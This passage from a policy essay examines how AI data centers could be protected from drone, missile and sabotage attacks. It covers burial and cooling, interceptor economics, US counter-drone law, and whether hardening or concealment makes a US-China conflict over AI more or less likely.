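The site would need 24 cubic meters of cooling water per second, more than a third of the average flow of the Thames in London. Four pipes, each two meters wide, could carry the water out of a mountain, and four more could bring cool water back. Air cooling is much less practical. Even if the air warmed by 20 degrees, the site would need about 42,000 cubic meters of it per second, enough to fill more than 80 large ventilation tunnels with a strong wind.

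Getting the heat out of the mountain is therefore feasible, but the site still needs somewhere to release it. Unless there is a river, lake or sea nearby, it needs large fields of cooling towers or fans on the surface, where an attacker can hit them. Storing the heat underground gains little time, because one hour's output would warm 43,000 cubic meters of water, about 17 Olympic swimming pools, by 20 degrees.

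Burying a data center protects its chips better than its operation, because an attacker could still shut down the site by destroying its coolers or substation. The owner could restart the site after replacing that equipment.

Existing underground data centers use much less than a gigawatt. One of the largest, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter, occupies a former mineral mine on the Norwegian coast and uses cold fjord water for cooling. Its owners planned for about 200 megawatts. The Chinese company Tencent has a data center in mountain tunnels in Guizhou with room for about 300,000 servers. If each server uses 300 to 500 watts, together they would use 90 to 150 megawatts. The Pionen data center, in a Cold War shelter under Stockholm, is far smaller than either.

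Space is less of a problem than these sizes suggest. An AI rack draws over 100 kilowatts, according to the Modern War Institute article, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. A gigawatt of AI chips would fit in about 10,000 racks, though packing the chips more tightly doesn't reduce their heat. Lefdal's planned 120,000 square meters would give each rack 12 square meters.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about today's gigawatt campuses, though their claim is weaker for sites of 100 or 200 megawatts. A country with suitable mountains and cold water could build five sites the size of Lefdal instead of one large campus. But digging tunnels could add years to construction.

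Burial also works better against some rivals than others. A modest depth of rock would stop Iran's drones and probably most of its missiles, but the United States has bombs built for sites as deep as Fordow. Burial would therefore reduce the Gulf's exposure to Iran more than China's exposure to the United States.

### Jammers, guns and interceptors

Active defenses stop a weapon before it reaches its target. Jammers block the radio signals that many drones use for control or navigation. They are cheap to use repeatedly, but they do nothing against a drone that doesn't need those signals, and they can disrupt phones and aircraft nearby. Guns are also fairly cheap to fire, but each one protects only a few kilometers, and falling rounds can endanger people in nearby towns.

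Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Ukraine uses many of them, and each costs a few thousand dollars. In August 2026 a San Francisco startup announced a version for data centers, airports and power grids, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). Only a few expensive systems can stop ballistic missiles. The best known is the American Patriot, whose newest missiles cost about $4 million each.

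Falling debris can cause damage even when a missile or drone is successfully intercepted, so a data center's defenses have to reach well beyond its fence.

### How much gets through

The UAE published unusually detailed figures on Iranian attacks early in the 2026 war. By March 3 it had detected 812 drones, 186 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks*, in The Global Filipino Magazine, reports that air defenses shot down 755 of the drones and the other 57 landed in the country, a leakage rate of 7%. The defenses destroyed 172 of the ballistic missiles, while 13 fell into the sea and one landed on Emirati soil.

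An earlier official count, in Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence*, recorded 689 drones, of which 44 landed. Between the two counts, 13 of the 123 additional drones landed, or about 11%. These numbers are too small to prove that the defense was weakening.

These are a wartime government's own figures, and a drone that landed in the UAE may not have hit anything valuable. But two of the drones that got through presumably hit Amazon's data centers, so a 93% success rate was not enough to keep them running. Later totals are less useful. Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026) reports that the UAE had "engaged" 519 ballistic missiles and 2,210 drones by April 6, but it doesn't give the number that got through.

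Through August, more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allies also damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

Ukraine's defenses have faced far more drones for much longer. In 2025 its air force typically reported stopping 80% to 90% of Russia's long-range drones, including decoys and drones that jamming sent off course. Even at that rate, many drones can get through over a year. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones in 2025, so if 15% got through, that would be about 7,500. Ukraine usually stopped well under half of the ballistic missiles.

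### When a bad exchange is worth it

Attacking a data center is much cheaper than defending it. The energy executive Joe Dominguez made this point in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) when he asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. His comparison is misleading, though, because most public estimates put a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, and one drone would damage part of a building, not destroy a whole campus. The defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the damage it prevents, not with the price of the drone.

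Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $35,000 each, for a total of $3.5 million. Each drone that gets through does $100 million of damage, an invented figure. The defender fires two interceptors at each drone, either interceptor drones at $5,000 each or Patriot missiles at $4 million each. Interceptor drones let 20% through, also an invented figure, and Patriots let 7% through, the rate for the UAE's defenses as a whole.

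| Defense | Cost of interceptors | Drones that get through | Damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Interceptor drones | $1 million | 20 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Patriots | $800 million | 7 | $700 million | $1.5 billion |
| Interceptor drones, then Patriots | $161 million | 1.4 on average | $140 million | $301 million |

A defender who uses only Patriots spends about 230 times as much as the attacker but saves $8.5 billion overall. Firing two Patriots at a drone is worthwhile if the drone would otherwise do more than about $8.6 million of damage on average. The combination in the last row is cheaper and works better, although a large enough raid could overwhelm both layers at once.

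The supply of interceptors is a tighter limit than their price. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025. At that rate, firing two at each of the 2,210 drones the UAE engaged by April 6 would have used up more than seven years of production. Firing two at each of the 519 ballistic missiles would have used up more than a year and a half of production. A defender therefore needs cheap weapons for the drones, mainly to save the expensive interceptors for missiles that cheaper weapons can't stop.

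The table also leaves out radars, launchers and crews. A complete Patriot battery with missiles costs roughly $1 billion, or 2.5% of the price of a $40 billion campus. That is affordable for one campus, but the United States has only a few dozen batteries and also needs them to defend its bases, cities and allies.

### The price of dispersal

Dispersal makes active defense more expensive. If the owner of a $40 billion campus splits it into ten distant sites, giving each its own Patriot battery would cost 25% of that sum instead of 2.5%. In practice, the owner would have to leave the smaller sites without batteries and rely on there being too many of them to be worth attacking.

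Splitting a training run across several sites also requires fast network links, because the sites have to keep combining their updates to the model. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update contains 16 trillion bits. A link that carries one trillion bits per second needs 16 seconds to send it. If each training step takes 10 seconds of computation and the chips wait for the update, the run takes 2.6 times as long as it would with no delay. A link 100 times faster would add less than 2% to the run's length.

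Distance itself matters less, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five thousandths of a second.

Developers can also send updates less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train by itself for hundreds of steps before it shares its results. With 500 steps between updates, even the slow link in the example would add only about 0.3% to the training time. But the copies of the model drift apart between updates, which can make the final model worse. The early tests also used small models.

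AI developers can already train a single model across multiple sites. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers. In 2025 Nvidia reported training a model with 340 billion weights at two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart, with about 96% of the efficiency of a single site. The startup Prime Intellect had earlier trained a model with 10 billion weights using machines on three continents. Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber network to link its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin.

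Epoch AI analyzed a 10-gigawatt training run spread across sites thousands of kilometers apart and found it feasible, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first because they are simpler. Without a military reason to disperse, companies will probably split training across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Dispersal should become easier as more of training consists of models attempting tasks, since separate sites can run the attempts and send back the results.

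Spreading computing over distant sites makes the links between them targets too. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) recommends spreading important government computing in this way, but also describes a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan that broke undersea cables, which took 49 days to repair. Cutting a link is less damaging than destroying a campus, because each site can still serve customers or train a smaller model alone.

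### Who may shoot down a drone

In the United States, the owner of a data center generally may not shoot down or jam a drone flying over it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime, and other laws restrict jamming and hacking. These rules matter most for small drones in peacetime or early in a crisis, when nobody knows who is flying them. They would not stop the armed forces from defending the country against a foreign missile attack.

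Some federal agencies have had authority to stop dangerous drones for years. In December 2025 Congress extended that authority to state and local police through the SAFER SKIES Act, and rules issued in July 2026 set the conditions. Officers can take an online course to qualify to detect and track drones, but they need two weeks of training at an FBI center in Alabama to disable them. The center had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

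The rules suit planned events better than surprise attacks. Police must give at least 30 days' notice before an operation to disable drones, and an officer with only the online qualification may not disable one even in an emergency, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Critical infrastructure can get a standing plan for up to a year, which would help a data center if its local police had trained officers and equipment, but most police forces don't have these yet.

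Even detecting drones has been legally uncertain. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the July rules left it unclear whether infrastructure owners could use radio receivers to locate drones (Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). In late November the Justice Department concluded that police may use most detection tools, including radar and radio receivers, without breaking surveillance laws. Wilkinson (2026), in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*, notes that the approved ways of stopping a drone remain limited. The department's reasoning may also help private owners because it depends on what the tools collect, but the opinion is about police.

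In May, the Federal Aviation Administration (2026) proposed a rule that would let owners of some data centers apply for a ban on most drone flights overhead. Owners now need a government sponsor, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The ban would be only a legal boundary and would give owners no new right to detect or stop drones. It would make an unauthorized drone easier to recognize as suspicious but wouldn't deter a saboteur.

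The proposal's criteria also don't fit AI well. A data center would qualify if losing it could badly damage national security or several industries that depend on its services. A campus that serves millions of customers would probably qualify, but one that only trains the next model might not, even though a rival could have more reason to attack it.

The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, would go further by letting trained security staff at high-risk private sites disable drones. The bill names nuclear plants and important parts of the grid but not data centers, though the Department of Homeland Security could add them. According to AAAE's *Airport Alert*, the SAFER SKIES Act also requires a report to Congress in December 2026, a year after the act became law, on how to extend these powers to infrastructure owners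 if police can't protect their sites.

### Who pays

Companies pay for their own walls, guards and spare equipment, while governments pay for air defense. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that technology companies have no armies or air defenses. Local police bear part of the cost of responding to small drones. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need the industry's support to plan and train. Cotton's bill would authorize $250 million in grants through 2031 for all eligible sites, about a quarter of the price of one Patriot battery.

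A company has little reason to buy protection against a war. Even if it could legally own a $1 billion air defense system, the purchase would pay off only if it lowered the chance of losing a $40 billion campus by at least 2.5 percentage points. The owner of a site in Texas could reasonably doubt that the risk was that high. The country might still want the protection, because it would lose more than the owner if the campus were destroyed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes this argument about cyberattacks, and adds that security is cheaper to build in from the start than to add later. A government that wants stronger roofs or spare cooling equipment would therefore do best to require or fund them before construction begins.

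The split between private ownership of data centers and government control of air defense is less of an obstacle in the Gulf, where state-backed companies own many of the sites. The analyst Jesse Marks, quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, argues that Gulf governments should defend data centers as they already defend oil refineries and desalination plants. But interceptors assigned to data centers can't also protect desalination plants.

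## Whether protection and concealment make war less likely

Concrete roofs, spare chillers and interceptors limit what a rival can destroy and may also affect whether it attacks. The rival might give up on a strike that would no longer work, or it might conclude that the owner is preparing something that must be stopped soon. Writers on AI deterrence disagree about which reaction is more likely, so they give governments nearly opposite advice.

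### The case for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, because MAIM restrains a bid for dominance only while rivals can see and disable the project behind it. A state that makes its projects very hard to disable escapes this restraint, so its rivals will suspect that it is seeking dominance.

This warning concerns a state that hardens its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation, after its rivals have already tried milder sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would give the rivals "ample confirmation" of the state's belligerent intentions. A company that stores spare transformers in case of hurricanes is not in that position. Hendrycks and Khoja also see a benefit in forcing a determined state to harden, because it has to spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research.

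Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is skeptical of deliberate vulnerability. He argues that the nuclear powers stayed vulnerable to each other mainly because missile defense is so difficult, not because they wanted to be. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. The American AI industry is so large, and has so much duplicate capacity, that keeping it vulnerable enough would be hard. Private companies own most of it, and their shareholders would be unlikely to agree to leave it easy to sabotage. Leaving sites open to Chinese sabotage would also leave them open to terrorists.

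Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticized MAIM soon after its publication. They argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it attacked, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to stop. They also predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

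Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can still push a rival toward less risky methods, and that any race to superintelligence would make both sides tense. The second reply is partly right, since China and the United States would fear each other's projects even without MAIM. But the advice against hardening comes from MAIM, and a state that follows it leaves its data centers easy to hit while its rival is ready to attack.

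### The case for riding out an attack

In Cold War planning, a nuclear force could "ride out" an attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate. Its commanders then didn't have to launch at the first warning, which might be false. Frelinger and Mueller apply the same idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy:

1. Much of the danger comes from the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, whether or not that is true.
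2. If a country's AI industry can absorb an attack and recover, an attacker gains little.
3. If the country can also counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, reaching AGI second is not a disaster.
4. A government that fears neither a strike nor second place has less reason to rush, or to strike first itself.

The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, says Frelinger and Mueller call the strategy relatively cheap and propose two new American bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer doubts it would be cheap, since hardening and duplicate capacity take money and engineers away from AI development. The reviewer also warns, much like Hendrycks and Khoja, that Beijing could read American hardening as preparation for a breakout.

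The reviewer's main objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that surviving the transition would only postpone a country's defeat. Resilience protects a state's own data centers but does not limit what its rival's data centers produce. If automated research could take a rival from rough parity to dominance within months, second place would still be a disaster, and the trailing state would still want to strike.

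Mazarr thinks such a sudden jump is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries will still need testing and new products will still need factories, so an advantage in AI may take years to become an advantage in power. On this view, no single moment would justify starting a war. By most accounts, he adds, Chinese experts also see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that a clear threshold could change these experts' minds.

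His alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines pledges of restraint, better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience. Resilience extends well beyond data centers to cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training the public. He considers resilience the most important part because he thinks a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism, is more likely than a sudden bid for dominance.

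The investment and the pledges work against each other. The United States already leads in AI, so Beijing may see the investment as racing even if Washington calls it not falling behind. Mueller makes a similar point about reputation, arguing that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and trust actions over words.

### Whose data centers get the protection

Neither argument deals much with cases where one side is far easier to hit. The earlier example can partly address them. A has 40 units of compute and B has 60. A can destroy 80% of B's compute, B can destroy 30% of A's, and whichever side strikes first halves the other's retaliation. Suppose protection cuts B's possible loss from 80% to 30%, and A's from 30% to 10%. Each side's other losses from war equal 100 points.

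| Side that gets protection | Possible loss (A, B) | Change in A's share if A attacks unprovoked | Change in B's share if B attacks unprovoked | Chance of enemy attack above which each prefers to strike first (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30%, 80% | +34 points | −4 points | 69%, 77% |
| Only B | 30%, 30% | +5 points | +5 points | 91%, 91% |
| Both | 10%, 30% | +8 points | −1 point | 94%, 94% |
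| Only A | 10%, 80% | +36 points | −10 points | 71%, 81% |

Protecting B, the more exposed side, removes most of A's temptation to attack and makes both sides slower to preempt. It also lets B gain slightly from attacking, whereas before B would have lost ground. This drawback is small compared with the other harms of war. Protecting both sides works about as well.

Protecting only A achieves little by comparison. A's temptation barely changes, because A already had little to lose from retaliation. But B can now destroy only 10% of A's compute, so it can hardly threaten to slow an AI project it fears. It would have to threaten A's ports or cities, or do nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about hardening applies best to this case. It applies poorly when B hardens instead, because both sides then have 30% at risk, which is close to the balance Hendrycks and Khoja want.

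The United States would be less vulnerable than China in a conventional missile war but probably more vulnerable in a campaign of sabotage against the grid. Spare American transformers would therefore narrow the sabotage gap, while missile defenses over American data center campuses would widen the missile gap. Chinese tunnels would narrow the missile gap, but Washington might still find them alarming. Each government can honestly describe its own protection as an effort to catch up.

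### Before the work is finished

Protection takes time to build, and a rival that sees its chance to attack disappearing may attack while it still can. This is another commitment problem, since B can't prove that it won't exploit its safety later.

Suppose that an unprovoked strike on B would leave A 66 points worse off, because A would lose 100 points from the war and gain 34 in compute share. A's leaders think B will later bid for dominance with probability q, and they would count a successful bid as a loss of 300 points.

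- If B's data centers stay exposed, A can wait and strike only if the bid comes. Waiting costs A 66 × q on average, which is always less than 66, so A waits.
- If B is about to finish protecting them, A will not be able to stop a later bid. Waiting then costs 300 × q, so A does better to strike now if q is above 66 ÷ 300, or 22%.

B's construction forces A to decide now whether to strike, a decision A could otherwise have put off, even though B may have no aggressive plans. The example exaggerates the danger in one way by assuming that a strike would end B's bid for good. A strike that delayed B by only a year or two would benefit A less, whether A struck early or late.

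The calculation also suggests that it is safer to build protection years before anyone expects superintelligence than during a crisis over it. If A thinks there is only a 10% chance of a bid, it expects to lose 30 points by waiting and lets B finish building. This favors the RAND strategy, provided governments start early. The state Hendrycks and Khoja describe hardens its facilities after its rivals have begun to sabotage it, which is about the worst time to do so.

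B can also shorten the dangerous period. It can stock a warehouse with spare cooling pumps quickly, whereas digging a mountain tunnel takes years and satellites can follow the progress. Protecting a new site before the chips arrive is safer still, since A never sees a valuable target that is about to become unreachable. Israel's attack on Osirak before the reactor started operating shows that some states act on such deadlines. But the United States protected its bombers in the 1950s without provoking a Soviet attack, so such a deadline doesn't make war inevitable.

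### Concealment

Hiding compute also makes it less exposed to attack, but unlike physical protection, it makes the compute harder for a rival to monitor. Satellites can see a data center's concrete roof, so a rival can watch a protected site about as easily as an unprotected one. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast visible, vulnerable projects with an "opaque, heavily hardened race", but a site can be well protected and still visible.

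*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, explains how secrecy can lead to war. In their model, a state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. The more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that wasn't building anything. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the 2003 US invasion of Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

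They find that vulnerability keeps the peace, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, when rivals can see each other's AI perfectly, but that it makes mistaken attacks more likely when visibility is poor, which supports RAND's view.

The American and Chinese governments can see each other's data centers but not much of the work inside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter equally. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold writes that Washington could also overestimate China's progress, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistook this for a surge toward superintelligence. Either government could also spread false information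 to seem further behind than it is, and if the other discovered this, it would trust later reassurances even less.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how hiding compute weakens reassurance. A starts with a 10% suspicion that B has a secret project, and its spies look for one. If B's sites are fairly open, the spies would find a real project 90% of the time, so finding nothing lowers A's suspicion to about 1%. If B hides much of its compute, the spies would find a real project only 40% of the time, and finding nothing lowers A's suspicion only to about 6%. If the hiding itself had raised A's initial suspicion to 35%, A's suspicion would still be about 24% after its spies found nothing. In the transition example, that would be enough for A to strike. But A could bomb only the sites it had found, so B's secrecy would have helped to provoke the attack while making it less effective.

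Kreps and colleagues present opposing views on how to respond to this. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Openness could help whichever of them is right, but a race gives both rivals strong reasons for secrecy.

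Secrecy also weakens deterrence by denial, because a hidden reserve of chips can't discourage a rival that doesn't know about it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study how states decide whether to disclose secret military capabilities. Disclosure can influence a rival, but it may also help the rival find a countermeasure. For AI compute, the sensible compromise is to announce that a reserve exists without saying where it is. But the rival may then suspect that the reserve doesn't exist, or that it is being used for a secret project.

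### Measures that might not alarm a rival

Mueller writes that nobody can "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". But he points out that many kinds of resilience threaten nobody, because they add little or no power to attack.

Spare equipment is the clearest example of protection that doesn't threaten a rival, since a stored transformer can't hurt anyone. Spares help less if the attacker can target something the owner hasn't duplicated. Spare chips are more likely to alarm a rival than spare transformers, because the rival can't tell a reserve from the start of a larger project.

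Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centers away from cities. Doing so, and keeping them away from military bases as well, would make an attack on them less likely to grow into a wider war. But it would also make an attack easier to order, because the attack would kill few people and hit no base. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, in which a state puts likely targets near civilians so that rivals expect escalation. Few governments could publicly justify that, and a remote site is the better choice if its owner also makes it hard to destroy.

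Inspection would address suspicion directly. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could verify the location of chips and use AI to help inspect data centers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about inspecting AI itself. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. But to learn what an AI model is for, they might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much.

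Counting chips and measuring electricity use would reveal less, and might be enough to show that a site is no larger than its owner claims, but would not show what the chips are doing. Inspectors would also learn where the pumps and transformers are, which a saboteur would need to know.

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. In wartime this might help an attacker spare civilian data centers. But a military would be reluctant to make its own AI recognizable, because that could also help an attacker target it.

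Publicly declared limits, such as a commitment not to hand AI research over entirely to AI systems, could also help, but they are easy to make and easy to break. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, countries keep having reasons to speed up until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. A limit that nobody can check might even make things worse if one side keeps it and later discovers that the other didn't.

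The United States and China could agree not to attack each other's AI data centers and the power plants that supply them. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about their nuclear facilities in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even though they have fought since then. A US-China agreement would fit Mazarr's proposal that the two countries formally renounce preempting each other's AI progress.

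Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably object that such an agreement gives up the threat that deters a bid for dominance. It would also be hardest to keep when one side believed the other was about to win, and a covert cyberattack could violate it without anyone being able to prove it. Mueller therefore considers the ability to trace attacks worth having under any strategy. India and Pakistan's promise was easier to keep because neither country expected the other's power reactors to make it dominant.

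Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. This would cost the government nothing and leave its data centers as safe as before. But AI companies raise money by promising enormous changes, and the Chinese government hears those promises too.
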